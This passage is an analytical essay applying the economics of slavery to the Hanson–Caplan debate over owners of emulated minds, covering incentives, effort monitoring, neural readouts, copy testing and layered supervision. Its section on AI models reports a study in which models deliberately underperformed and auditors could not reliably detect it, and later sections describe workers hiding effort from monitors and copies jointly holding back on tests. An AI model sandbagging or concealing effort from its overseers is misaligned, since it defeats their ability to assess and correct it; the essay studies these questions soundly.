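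Racism reduced both what slaves could pay for their freedom and what that freedom was worth. Free black people earned less than they would have in a fairer society, and kidnappers or courts could return them to slavery. Moes also thought that many owners disapproved of freeing slaves or never noticed that it could make them richer. This defence fits poorly with a theory that assumes owners want to be as rich as possible, particularly since, by Moes's own account, many industrial employers had noticed the possible gain.

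As with self-hire, owners may have seen that manumission could be profitable and still voted to forbid it because it harmed other owners. One Southerner wrote that anyone who freed a slave might be "inflicting the deadliest injury upon his neighbors". Cole reasons that legislatures would not have needed to ban manumission if owners had nothing to gain from it.

The low American rate therefore counts against Moes's broad claim that self-purchase would have been profitable for most owners, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim that it was profitable where supervision was expensive. Louisiana is better evidence for the narrower claim than the national rate, because slaves there kept buying their freedom after 1803 at prices above their market value, and owners who sold at those prices could have bought a replacement and kept the difference. Skilled slaves in towns where officials overlooked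 the law remain the hardest case for Barzel. Their owners could have let many more of them buy their freedom, and the records do not show whether they held back because they feared their neighbours, because they liked being masters, as Smith would have said, or because their slaves did not trust them.

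## Whether owners of emulated minds would concede anything: Hanson and Caplan

Skilled slaves in towns are the closest historical match for the workers in Robin Hanson's scenario. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson supposes that emulations are cheap to make and run, so an employer could train one and copy it a million times. He expects that, under competition, copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people would earn most wages. These copies would mostly work in virtual offices, typically at about a thousand times human speed, while ordinary humans retired on their investments.

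Hanson thinks some emulations could be slaves but sees no good reason to expect that most would be. His colleague Bryan Caplan (2016) thinks people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. He expects a large majority to be slaves in effect. Because he doubts emulations would be conscious, he calls this a great outcome for humans. The dispute over what would motivate emulations doesn't depend on consciousness, though, since an accurate emulation of someone who fears pain would act as that person does.

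### The exchange of 2016

Caplan began in June by asking why owners wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and why they wouldn't threaten them with pain. Hanson had argued in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well there. Caplan thought they avoided it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and Caplan believed that fear of execution had motivated them powerfully.

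Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answered that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly rely on other motives. He thought the few hundred most productive people alive were the best guide to emulations, and that pain doesn't drive them. But those people are free to quit, so their careers can't show how threats would affect workers who are not.

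Owners in the past had often added rewards to punishments, which Caplan attributed to their ignorance of what each slave could do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten, while an owner who knows what each slave can do can demand exactly that and will seldom have to carry out the threat. Similarly, in the earlier model of mistaken punishment, owners lose less by using threats when the signs of effort are more reliable. Caplan expected owners to know emulations' abilities well, since most would be copies of a few people.

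Caplan then checked five random pages of the book for Econlib and judged it about 80 per cent wrong, mainly because he expected emulations to have little personality and own nothing. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, counted 63 per cent wrong from the same comments and attributed half of that to the "robot-like" assumption. He had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did modern jobs best, though studies of modern workplaces are unlikely to have included tortured slaves.

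Caplan told Hanson to read the economics of slavery, and Hanson published a summary of it by early July. Later that month Caplan argued that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either. He expected humans to choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Morals and law aside, he argued, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is imperfect information about their ability, and owners could get good information by testing copies. He thought owners would also choose docile people to copy, so they would have little reason to fear an organised rebellion.

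At the end of July, Caplan graded Hanson's attempt to summarise his views. He wrote that owners treated domestic slaves better out of sympathy, because they saw them every day, but treated artisans and city slaves better because they knew too little about how productive those slaves were. Caplan therefore accepts an explanation much like Barzel's for the slaves who most resemble emulations. He concludes that owners would stop making concessions once they were better informed.

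### Four ways to divide the control of a worker

In *The Future of Slavery*, the summary he wrote for Caplan, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. He describes four common ways of allocating these rights, which he calls packages. These packages correspond roughly to arrangements that slave owners used.

| Package | Pain | Actions | Income | Closest historical case |
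|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Owner threatens it and often inflicts it | Owner dictates them | Owner takes it | Plantation gangs |
| Mixed control | Owner seldom inflicts it | Worker decides many details | Worker keeps a residual or gains status | Craftsmen, household servants, the task system |
| Debt | Creditor can impose it in rare cases | Worker mostly chooses job and lodging | Worker keeps what is left after paying | Self-hire |
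| Ransom | Owner sells this right back | Owner sells this right back | Owner sells this right back, often on credit | Self-purchase |

The task system fits least well, because slaves who missed their quota still risked a whipping and those who met it gained time instead of income. Ransom fits better. Hanson notes that ransom often turns the owner's rights into a debt held by someone better able to motivate and monitor the worker, and Maryland's manumission brokers arranged such deals.

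Hanson argues that slave owners used mixed control for complex jobs, where motivation matters more. He expects most emulations to have such jobs, and thinks full control would be efficient in only a few parts of their economy. He argues that legal ownership would add little to looser forms of control because slavery harms motivation, so "debt should be good enough." He concedes that monitoring workers and preventing their escape would become easier, which would help owners.

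Barzel explained that owners who allowed self-hire kept their legal title because it made the fee cheaper to collect. If lenders could easily track an emulation and its earnings, title would be worth less, as Hanson expects. But like the debtor in Barzel's model, an emulation that owed everything it earned above its running costs would be no better off than a slave. How much it kept would depend on the size of its debt, which Hanson's argument doesn't limit. He adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning emulations, but he estimates that wages would be within roughly a factor of four of running costs, which could still leave plenty for an owner to take.

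Hanson wrongly put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that they made up at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. The error matters because Hanson had cited the rarity of slavery as evidence against Caplan. Where slavery was legal and suited the main crop, slaves could make up more than half the population.

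Hansen also objected to Hanson's suggestion that poor credit markets might explain why slaves did not become debtors instead. Historians have found that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves, but those markets lent to owners. A slave who could not legally own property or make an enforceable contract might still have been unable to borrow.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson gives another reason to doubt that emulations would start out as slaves. The first scans would destroy the brain, so unless someone killed people to copy them, the first emulations would come from volunteers who expected decent treatment. But a volunteer would be much like a slave who pays for his freedom in advance. He cannot undo the scan, and the owner may gain by breaking the promise of decent treatment.

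An owner who wants more volunteers might keep his promises, as he did when other slaves were watching to see whether he freed the first one. But he might not need more volunteers. Hanson himself points out that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive emulation could fill a whole slave sector. He therefore thinks the most important question is which arrangement gets the most out of workers.

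### Knowing how hard someone works and knowing what they should do

Hanson lists attentiveness, pleasantness, discretion and creativity among the qualities complex jobs require. The first two are close to what Fenoaltea called care, which fear can spoil. A job needs discretion when the worker has to decide what to do because the owner doesn't know.

Hanson can't infer that complex work needs discretion without asking what the worker knows that the owner doesn't. Complex work doesn't always need much discretion from the owner's point of view. Elizabeth Keckley's dressmaking was skilled and intricate, but her customers could judge the result. Simple work can also need discretion, as when a boatman has to decide whether the river is safe to cross.

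When a worker knows something about the job that the owner doesn't, the owner can gain by letting him decide, even if the owner can measure effort perfectly. Suppose an emulated engineer can repair a machine in two ways (the numbers are invented). The right method earns the owner 100 and the wrong one earns 20. Each method is right half the time, and only the engineer can tell which. One method is more tedious, and he would need at least 7 to make up for the tedium. The owner can see exactly how hard he works and can force him to work as hard as he can on either method.

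| Arrangement | Average output | Kept by the engineer | Owner's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner orders a method | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Engineer chooses, with no reward or threat | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Engineer chooses and keeps a tenth of the output | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Engineer chooses, and the owner punishes a poor result | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An owner who chooses the method himself is right half the time. If he leaves the choice to the engineer but offers no incentive, the engineer always picks the easier method, which is also right half the time. If the engineer keeps a tenth of the output, the right choice brings him 10 instead of 2, and the extra 8 outweighs the tedium. The owner gives up 10 and ends up 30 better off. Knowing exactly how hard the engineer works doesn't help the owner, because the engineer works equally hard on either method.

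The last row supports Caplan. If a poor result proves that the engineer chose badly, the owner can threaten to punish the engineer and pay it nothing. So when a job requires discretion, a selfish owner has a reason to let the engineer control how it does the work, but not necessarily to give it any income. Hanson's mixed package includes both control and income, but his argument from complex jobs directly supports only control.

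Owners have more reason to pay when results depend partly on luck. The right repair may fail anyway, so an owner who punishes every failure will sometimes hurt an engineer who chose well. As in the earlier model, rewards become cheaper than threats if such mistakes are common and hurting the worker costs the owner enough. But hurting an emulation might cost its owner little if he had a saved copy.

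An owner may also not know what result is possible, like the owner of a blacksmith with a secret method. If he sets a high target anyway, as Baptist believed cotton planters did, and some machines are beyond repair, he will often punish the engineer for failing to fix them. He can avoid this by giving the engineer a share of the output instead.

Stalin's nuclear scientists seem to fit the last row of the table. The state needed their judgment and could see whether the bomb exploded. But the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that spies had obtained, so officials knew what was achievable and could check some of the scientists' work against it. The government also rewarded the leading scientists lavishly after the successful 1949 test. The case shows that people can do complex work under threat, but not that the threat alone was enough, or that it would have worked if nobody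 had known what to ask for.

The evidence from slavery doesn't settle the dispute either. Slave craftsmen could not quit, so Caplan can't dismiss their rewards as he dismisses evidence about free workers. But he can still argue, as he does, that their owners paid them out of ignorance. To decide between him and Hanson, we would need cases where owners could measure effort well and workers could not leave, but the work depended on the workers' judgment. Cotton picking met the first two conditions but required little judgment. Emulations' speed might make it harder for owners to avoid giving them discretion. As Peter McCluskey objected in a comment on Caplan's post, years could pass for the worker between a human owner's checks.

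Even an owner who would gain by leaving decisions to his workers might refuse. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson discusses a collection of advice that Southern slave owners wrote for one another in the mid-1800s. It gave him the impression that owners mostly used threats to enforce rules, not to make people work harder. Rules governed when slaves got up, whom they married, what they wore and when they washed, and owners usually punished violations with beatings. Hanson suspects that owners unconsciously used such rules to display dominance, which is close to Adam Smith's view of slave owners.

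Barzel could explain some of these rules as control over productive consumption, because sleep and diet affect the next day's work. A rule about whom slaves could talk to is harder to explain that way. Hanson reasons that a more competitive world will have less close control if such control is inefficient, and more if it is efficient. But cotton planters also sold their crop in a competitive market, and competition did not drive out owners who imposed too many rules. Competition among owners of emulations might have to be much fiercer than it was among planters before it forced them to make even the concessions that would make them richer.

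### Choosing minds that serve willingly

An owner would hardly need threats or payments if his workers already wanted what he wanted. Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend anything on frightening them. Some Southern owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile. Caplan thinks copying would get the same result faster, since an owner could copy someone who was already docile.

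Hanson looked for data on how docility affected the value of slaves and found none. He then turned to the standard five-trait model of personality. Psychologists who use it group docility with being submissive and dependent. Docile people tend mainly to be more neurotic, but also more agreeable and less open to new experience. Neurotic people are less productive, and the effect of openness varies with the job. Only agreeableness suggests that a docile person would be a better worker in most jobs today.

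These are tendencies in large groups, and an owner needs only one person to copy. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the talent for a job, one in 1,000 is docile enough, and the two traits are unrelated. Among eight billion people, about 800 would have both. Even if talented people were only a tenth as likely as others to be docile, there would be about 80. The owner would still have to find and scan them. He would also probably have to accept less ability, because the best of 80 people is unlikely to match the best of the 800,000 who have the talent.

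In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argues that owners would value docility above everything else only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, which would make slaves expensive to keep. If owners prevented rebellion by choosing extremely docile minds, those workers would be poorly suited to being creative, thinking carefully or persuading others. Free workers would have the advantage in both cases. This is a good argument if docile workers are passive and the job calls for more than following instructions.

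Caplan's "robot-like" workers aren't necessarily passive. He described them as workaholics and expected them to identify with their owners' interests. An engineer who waits for the owner to choose a repair is no help if the owner can't tell which one is right, but an engineer who wants the owner to prosper will pick the right repair without any reward. Hanson also expects successful emulations to be agreeable, conscientious workaholics, so he and Caplan disagree less about their character than the argument over robots suggests. An owner would benefit from letting devoted workers make decisions but would have no selfish reason to pay them.

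A worker can be devoted to a job without being devoted to an owner. Many people who work very hard care about their profession, their colleagues or the problem they are working on, and their aims can diverge from an employer's. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such copies might need little supervision from one another. Their loyalty to the group would help an owner only as long as the group shared his aims, and if the group did not share them, that loyalty would make the copies better at acting together.

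Owners might also alter minds after copying them. In a review of the book, which Hanson quotes at length in *Alexander on Age of Em*, the writer Scott Alexander expected owners to suppress the sex drive almost at once and use stimulants, until workers thought only about the task. Hanson replied that much of what looks like wasted time is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, apparently for reasons mostly unrelated to motivation. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and those who build relationships with colleagues often do better than those who attend only to the task.

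If Hanson is right, an owner would allow even a perfectly willing worker some rest and company. In Barzel's terms these would be productive consumption, like a field hand's food, and the owner would supply only as much as paid for itself. Hanson's argument also depends on his assumption that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to make more than limited changes to them. A reader of his blog objected that running minds on computers would make it far easier to try out changes and undo the failures. If so, owners might gradually learn which parts of a person's inner life they could remove and still get the work done.

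In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider AI systems whose aims differ from ours, as they would if selection and training had failed to make them willing. They use game theory to argue that humans and capable AI systems with conflicting aims would each have reason to attack first, even though both would lose by fighting. They propose giving such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, so that both sides would gain more from continued trade than from conflict. This resembles the planter's belief that a slave with a well-stocked poultry house would not run away. But their argument applies to systems powerful enough to threaten humans. An owner who could switch off an emulation at will would have less to fear from it, and so less reason to grant it rights in return for cooperation.

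## Whether reading an emulated mind would measure its effort

Caplan expects owners to learn what emulations can do by testing copies of them. An owner might also try to read a worker's effort directly from its simulated brain. The computer running an emulation must hold the state of every simulated neuron, so whoever controls the computer could read any of these states without disturbing the worker. If these readings measured effort cheaply, owners would lose the main reason Barzel gives for conceding anything to slaves.

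### What an owner might want to know

An owner who asks whether someone is working hard may want to know several things, and reading neurons would reveal some of them much better than others. Nobody has an emulation to read, so the answers in the table are judgments.

| What the owner wants to know | Would the state of every neuron show it? | What finding out would take |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the worker is attending to the job | Probably, from moment to moment | A way to recognise thoughts about the job, adjusted to each person |
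| How tired he is | Partly | A comparison with the same mind when rested |
| How hard he could try | No | Trials under different conditions |
| Whether he intends to hold back | Only while he has it in mind | Continuous reading, or questions that make him think of it |
| Whether his work is good | No, only what he thinks of it | Inspecting the work or waiting for the results |

Attention is probably the easiest to read, but an owner who punished every lapse could lose other things he valued, as a planter could when he pushed pickers only to increase the weight they picked. Tiredness is harder to interpret. Hanson expects that emulations won't tire physically, but they could still tire mentally, and psychologists disagree about whether mental fatigue is a loss of ability or a growing reluctance to go on. If it is partly reluctance, an owner who could read it perfectly still wouldn't know whether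 the worker couldn't continue or didn't want to.

The hardest thing to read is how much more a worker could do. Suppose the readings show that an engineer is doing exactly 60 units of mental work an hour (an invented measure). He is working at his limit if 60 is the most he can keep up, but holding back two-fifths of his effort if he could keep up 100. His neurons might be doing much the same thing in either case, because their activity reflects what he is doing now, not what he would do under pressure. A complete emulation does contain the answer, in the sense that it would respond to pressure as he would, but the owner would have to test it by applying the pressure and watching the response.

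A worker may also hold back without any intention that an owner could find. A field hand who had hoed slowly for years could keep doing so out of habit, without deciding to each morning. An owner also couldn't judge the quality of a repair by reading the engineer's mind, since the engineer may work as hard as he can and choose the wrong method, believing it is right.

Inspection would help more when the worker knows about a fault that the owner can't see. If an owner could have read a careless ploughman's memory of the day, he might have learned that evening that the ploughman had hurt the mule.

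### Why a complete record is not a measurement

Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers could build an emulation by understanding only how each type of brain cell processes signals, without knowing why this works at higher levels of organisation. If he is right, an owner could have a working emulation, and read every number inside it, long before anyone knew which patterns indicated effort.

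To find those patterns, someone would have to collect brain states from times when they already knew how hard the person was trying, look for what the states had in common, and test it on new cases. But owners have trouble observing effort. An owner can make a task harder or offer a bigger reward, but then he may only learn how the brain responds to hard tasks and rewards.

He could also ask the worker to try a little, then moderately, then as hard as possible, and record each attempt. A worker who knew their purpose would have a reason to pass off moderate effort as his utmost. This is the ratchet effect again, and here it would distort the measure, so every later reading would overstate his effort.

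Copying offers a partial way around this. A volunteer might calibrate the readings honestly before the scan, when he had no quota to worry about, and the calibration would at first apply to all his copies. It would become less reliable as the copies learned different jobs, because learning changes the brain.

### What researchers can read from people

Researchers can already estimate mental effort in living people, though only roughly. Pupils widen when people think hard, even in constant light. In *Pupil Diameter and Load on Memory*, Kahneman and Beatty (1966) read people strings of digits to remember. The listeners' pupils widened as they heard more digits and narrowed as they repeated them.

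Fear and excitement also widen the pupils, so a worker who was idling and afraid of discovery might seem to be concentrating. Granholm and colleagues (1996), in *Pupillary Responses Index Cognitive Resource Limitations*, found that when people heard more digits than they could hold in memory, their pupils began to shrink. A narrow pupil can therefore mean either that a worker isn't trying or that the task is too hard for him.

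Electrodes on the scalp can do better under laboratory conditions. Grimes and colleagues (2008), in *Feasibility and Pragmatics of Classifying Working Memory Load with an Electroencephalograph*, trained a computer to judge from brain waves how much people were holding in memory. At best, it picked the right level 99 per cent of the time when there were two levels and 88 per cent when there were four. It was less accurate when trained on one version of the task and tested on another.

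In the earlier model of mistaken punishment, an owner with a sign that was right 99 times in 100 would usually rely on threats. But these figures are for memory load, and an able person can carry the same load with less strain. The researchers also set the load themselves, so they knew the right answers in advance, and the volunteers had no reason to deceive anyone.

People who want to hide something are harder to read. Ganis and colleagues (2011), in *Lying in the Scanner*, used brain scans to identify people who were concealing that they recognised a date. The method worked on everyone at first, but its accuracy fell to 33 per cent after the researchers taught volunteers to make tiny, hidden movements of a finger or toe when they saw certain other dates. A record of every neuron would expose these movements, but an emulated worker might get a similar effect by calling up a private thought.

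An owner would have much better data than these researchers did. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), neither scalp electrodes nor the usual brain scans can pick out individual neurons. Finer data should make readings more accurate, but the owner would still need known examples of effort, and his workers would still have a reason to mislead him.

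### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary might write much as she does, but they class it as a simulation because it doesn't produce sentences the way her brain does. An inspector should therefore be able to apply what neuroscientists know about tired brains to an emulation of a tired worker, but perhaps not to a simulation that did the job equally well.

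Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, only for small animals. In September 2026, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* announced a map of 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The largest human sample imaged in such detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. People have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

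Recording what neurons do has proved harder than mapping them. By 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm that has only about 300. Most such recordings are too slow to follow individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody can yet work out what neurons do from wiring alone. An emulation would remove the recording problem, since the computer would already hold the data on neural activity, but somebody would still have to interpret the data.

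In March 2026, Eon Systems described a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, and ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing model of a fly's body. The company acknowledges that the model largely leaves out internal state, learning and hormones, although hunger, arousal and recent experience change how a real fly responds. An owner interested in an emulated mind's tiredness or motivation would want to read much the same things, which present models mostly lack.

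Eon Systems feeds signals into the virtual fly's visual neurons but calls them somewhat "decorative", because they don't yet have much influence on what the fly does. Even perfectly accurate readings of those neurons would mislead someone trying to explain the fly's movements.

Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington answered with *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate between the two until the fly walked. The result shows that realistic behaviour is weak evidence of a realistic brain. One reviewer objected that the worm's neurons can produce rhythms, which are useful for walking, so the model may not be as meaningless as its makers supposed. The reviewer also asked how they could have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't deliberately built one. The owner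 of an emulation would have the same difficulty, because good work alone wouldn't prove that its internal states were those of the person he had scanned.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who co-wrote the 2025 report, accepts part of this criticism. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

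Emulating a person is still far off. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, another of the report's authors, expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades. He also writes that we don't yet understand how the firing of neurons relates to personality. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also suggests a few decades. These forecasts may be optimistic, as they come from people who work on brain emulation or closely with those who do.

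Even then, saving everything would take a lot of storage. Zanichelli and colleagues, in the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Suppose the owner saves each neuron's state 200 times a second, using one byte each time. An eight-hour working day would then take up about 500 petabytes, over a hundred times the memory needed to run the worker.

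The owner would therefore have to choose which signals to save, so he would need to know in advance which ones matter. He could instead save the whole mind occasionally and rerun the hours he wanted to examine, but each rerun would take about as much computing as the original work.

### What AI models suggest

The makers of current AI models can already read every value inside them and interpret some of what they find. For example, Gurnee and colleagues reported in July 2026 on internal representations that researchers can read. But this access hasn't settled whether a model is doing its best. In Taylor and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. The second team could test the models' behaviour, read their internal values or train them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were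 holding back. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

This is limited evidence about emulations. An emulated brain would have the same parts as a human one, so its owner could draw on neuroscience and on people's reports of their own fatigue and effort. AI models have no living counterpart. But a developer can usually hold a model's settings fixed while studying it in use, whereas an emulation that learned on the job would keep changing. Training also brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, and an owner might not understand brains well enough to do anything similar to an emulation.

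### Shallow mind reading

Hanson describes a way to read minds in which a computer could copy the pattern of activity in one area of a worker's brain into the matching area of another emulation's brain. The second emulation would then share some of the worker's thoughts or sensations, though Hanson expects this to reach only the surface of the mind. This method might avoid the problem of interpretation, because the second emulation would recognise the worker's strain or boredom much as it recognises its own, and nobody would need to know which patterns mean effort.

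Reading a mind to measure its effort should work best between recent copies of the same person, whose brains are still nearly identical. Between two different people, the same pattern of neural activity might mean different things, and someone would have to translate it. A copy would also know from experience what its own hardest work feels like, so it could judge how close the worker was to his limit, which a stranger couldn't learn from the neurons.

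But the copy would have to tell the owner the truth. If it expected to return to the same job, it would have the same reason as the worker to pretend that the quota was exhausting. The owner might do better with what Hanson calls a spur, a copy that is made for a short task and then ends or retires. Hanson suggests that police could use spurs to search private information and report only violations of the law. An owner could similarly have a spur read a worker's mind and give a yes or no answer, then end the spur.

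The spur might sympathise with the worker even though it would not have to face him afterwards. McCluskey argued in his comment on Caplan's post that emulated managers would feel for their workers for the same reason human managers do. Asking a second spur to confirm the answer wouldn't help much, since two copies with the same sympathies would probably tell the same lie.

### Checks that come years apart

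McCluskey's main objection was that fast workers would live through years between checks. If a human owner checks each worker once a day, a worker running at a thousand times human speed lives through a thousand days between checks, or about 2.7 years. McCluskey, who put the gap at three or four years, compared it to the longest sea voyages of past centuries and doubted that slavery had worked well under such conditions. The fastest managers might do thousands of years of work between checks. He concluded that owners would have excellent information about ability only if the work was fairly uniform and stayed that way for long periods of the workers' time.

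A shipowner knew little about a voyage until the ship came home, but the owner of an emulation could keep some record of the time between checks. He couldn't review 2.7 years of work in a day, but he could pick parts of it at random. In the earlier model, a worker who tries hard bears a cost \(e\), and the owner's sign of effort is wrong with probability \(q\). If the owner examines only a fraction \(s\) of the work, the punishment for apparent shirking has to be

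\[
P \ge \frac{e}{s(1-2q)}.
\]

With \(e = 6\) and a reading that is wrong one time in ten, the punishment has to be 7.5 if the owner examines everything and 7,500 if he examines a thousandth. He punishes a thousandth as often but a thousand times as severely, so his expected loss from mistaken punishments stays the same if the damage to him is proportional to the pain. Rare checks could therefore keep people working if the owner could make such an extreme threat and they believed it. However, the damage may not be proportional for a punishment so severe that it ruins the worker.

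Random checks are less useful for work that requires judgment. To assess a repair from two years ago, the owner would have to reconstruct what the engineer knew then. By the time of the check, the engineer might have repeated a mistaken approach hundreds of times. McCluskey expected a company under close human control to be too static to compete with one that gave its managers more discretion. His objection is therefore stronger against human owners who want to direct the work than against those who only want to know whether anyone is idling.

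The owner could have fast emulations do the checking. Hanson expects managers to run faster than the people they manage and to supervise more of them. But he expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a supervisor who runs ten times as fast in order to watch ten workers continuously would cost about as much as those ten workers. Running supervisors faster solves the delay but doesn't make supervision cheaper, so any savings have to come from reading only part of what each worker does.

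Suppose one supervisor, running at the workers' speed and costing as much as one of them, can adequately check \(k\) workers by sampling. The supervisors may shirk or lie, so they need supervisors too. With many layers, the total cost per worker, measured in the cost of running one worker, approaches

\[
\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k^2}+\frac{1}{k^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{k-1}.
\]

| Workers each supervisor can check | Cost of all supervision per worker | Cost if each emulation costs 38 to run |
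|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 2 | 1 | 38 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

In the self-hire example, where upkeep was 38, the owner preferred supervision only if its costs and the remaining shirking totaled less than 25. He could stay under that limit with three workers per supervisor if they shirked very little, but not with two. If shallow mind reading required each supervisor to share every moment of one worker's experience, each new layer of supervisors would cost as much as the layer below it. Checking only some moments would be much cheaper, but it would require harsher threats or better judgment about when to look.

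If each supervisor oversaw ten workers, a million workers would need 100,000 supervisors, who would need 10,000 supervisors of their own, and so on up to a single emulation at the top. The human owner would have to rely largely on what this emulation told him. If he checked on it daily, it would experience 2.7 years between checks, even if it ran no faster than the workers. Its work would be among the hardest for him to judge, because it would have to decide which reports to believe and what to do about them. He might have to concede something to it, as rice planters did when they had their drivers' crops worked for them, even if he conceded nothing to the million workers.

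## Testing copies and restoring saved states

A human owner who can check a fast worker only once in several years of the worker's life would want to set a target in advance. Caplan suggested that the owner find one by creating a few dozen copies of a worker, giving them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and seeing what they achieve. The owner would then threaten later copies with horrible pain if they did worse.

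### Holding every copy to the best result

The ratchet effect prevented planters from testing a slave's limits this way, since a strong slave gained by appearing weak. But if the owner of an emulation deletes the test copies afterwards, those copies never have to work under the quota they helped to set. Copies also start out with the same abilities, so one copy's best result shows roughly what the others could do. The owner also loses less by carrying out a threat. A planter who killed a slow slave lost the price of a slave, while an owner who deletes a slow copy loses only the computing spent on it.

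Whether the test pays depends on how many workers will do the same job. In the earlier example, an owner netted 60 a year from a worker who cost 40 to keep if he knew exactly what to demand and could enforce it at no cost, and 35 if he charged a fixed fee instead. Suppose he runs 30 test copies at full effort for a year and can't use what they produce. The test costs him 1,200, and with \(N\) later copies doing the same job for a year, it beats the fixed fee if

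\[
60 - \frac{1200}{N} > 35, \quad\text{or}\quad N > 48.
\]

| Later copies doing the same job | Cost of the test per copy | Owner's net per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | −1,140 |
| 48 | 25 | 35 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 57.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 59.88 |

Someone whose life is at stake can do more in one day than he can keep up every day, so an owner who set the quota from a one-day test would wear his workers out. A longer test avoids this mistake, and at a thousand times human speed a year-long test takes less than nine hours.

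The test is nearly useless for a task that nobody will do twice. An owner who wants a new kind of machine repaired could have 30 copies repair it under threat, but the test itself would produce the repair, at 30 times the cost. In his summary of the economics of slavery, Hanson mentions information rents, the income that workers can keep because they know the details of the work better than the owner does. If the work keeps changing, workers will keep learning things that earlier tests did not reveal.

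The test also works badly when quality is hard to judge. If the owner counts only how many files a clerk closes, frightened copies will close them carelessly, like cotton pickers who left leaf in the cotton to add weight. Later copies could then meet the quota only by being careless too. An expert could examine the test copies' work, but this wouldn't show how carefully 10,000 later copies were working. The owner could give one file in twenty to a second copy and compare the answers, which would add about 5 per cent to his costs. This would catch random mistakes, but it would probably miss shortcuts, because two copies of the same person would tend to take the same ones.

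### One quota for identical workers

Barzel argued that setting one quota for people of unequal strength wastes output. In the earlier example, it wasted 24 rows. If every copy of a clerk can process between 39 and 41 files a day, a quota of 39 wastes at most two files a day per copy. The owner could also pick the best trainee to copy. Hanson expects an emulation economy to favor large differences in productivity among trainees but small ones among workers.

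A task system would therefore probably be cheaper to run with copies than with slaves, though this is an inference from Barzel's argument, and nobody has had identical workers to test it on. The owner would no longer need several classes of worker, and a quota that suited one copy would not exhaust another. But he could also set the quota close to every copy's limit. On the rice coast, a strong worker had free afternoons partly because the quota had to suit weaker people as well.

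Copies might still have some free time because the difficulty of the work varies, even if their ability doesn't. Suppose a copy can process 40 files on an ordinary day but only 30 when the files are difficult, and the owner can't tell which kind of day it is. If he set a quota of 40, he would punish good work on difficult days. If he set it at 30, a copy would finish an ordinary ten-hour day two and a half hours early. If he handed out more files whenever this happened, copies would have a reason to make every day look difficult. This is the ratchet effect again, except that the copies would be hiding how easy the work is instead of how able they are.

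The owner would still be tempted to take the free time back. A slave got the same rations whether he finished at noon or at four, but an emulation uses hardware for as long as it runs. The owner would save a quarter of that day's running costs by pausing a copy as soon as it finished. A copy that had been working fast for the free time would then have no reason to hurry.

### When every copy holds back

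Copies that guess the purpose of the test may all hold back. Suppose the owner tests 30 copies of a clerk who can process 40 files a day but could pretend his limit was 20. The owner keeps the ten copies that do the most, drawing lots if they tie, and deletes the rest. The owner then sets the quota for the remaining copies at the best result. A copy values life under a quota of 20 at 10, life under a quota of 40 at 6, and deletion at 0 (the numbers are invented). The table shows the value a copy can expect.

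| What this copy does | If the others hold back | If the others try hard |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3.3 | 0 |
| Tries hard | 6 | 2 |

The test might fail even though each copy gets more by trying hard, whatever the others do. All 30 copies remember the same life and face the same problem, so they will probably reach the same conclusion, and each can expect 3.3 if they all hold back but only 2 if they all try hard. The copies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does worse when each player pursues his own advantage.

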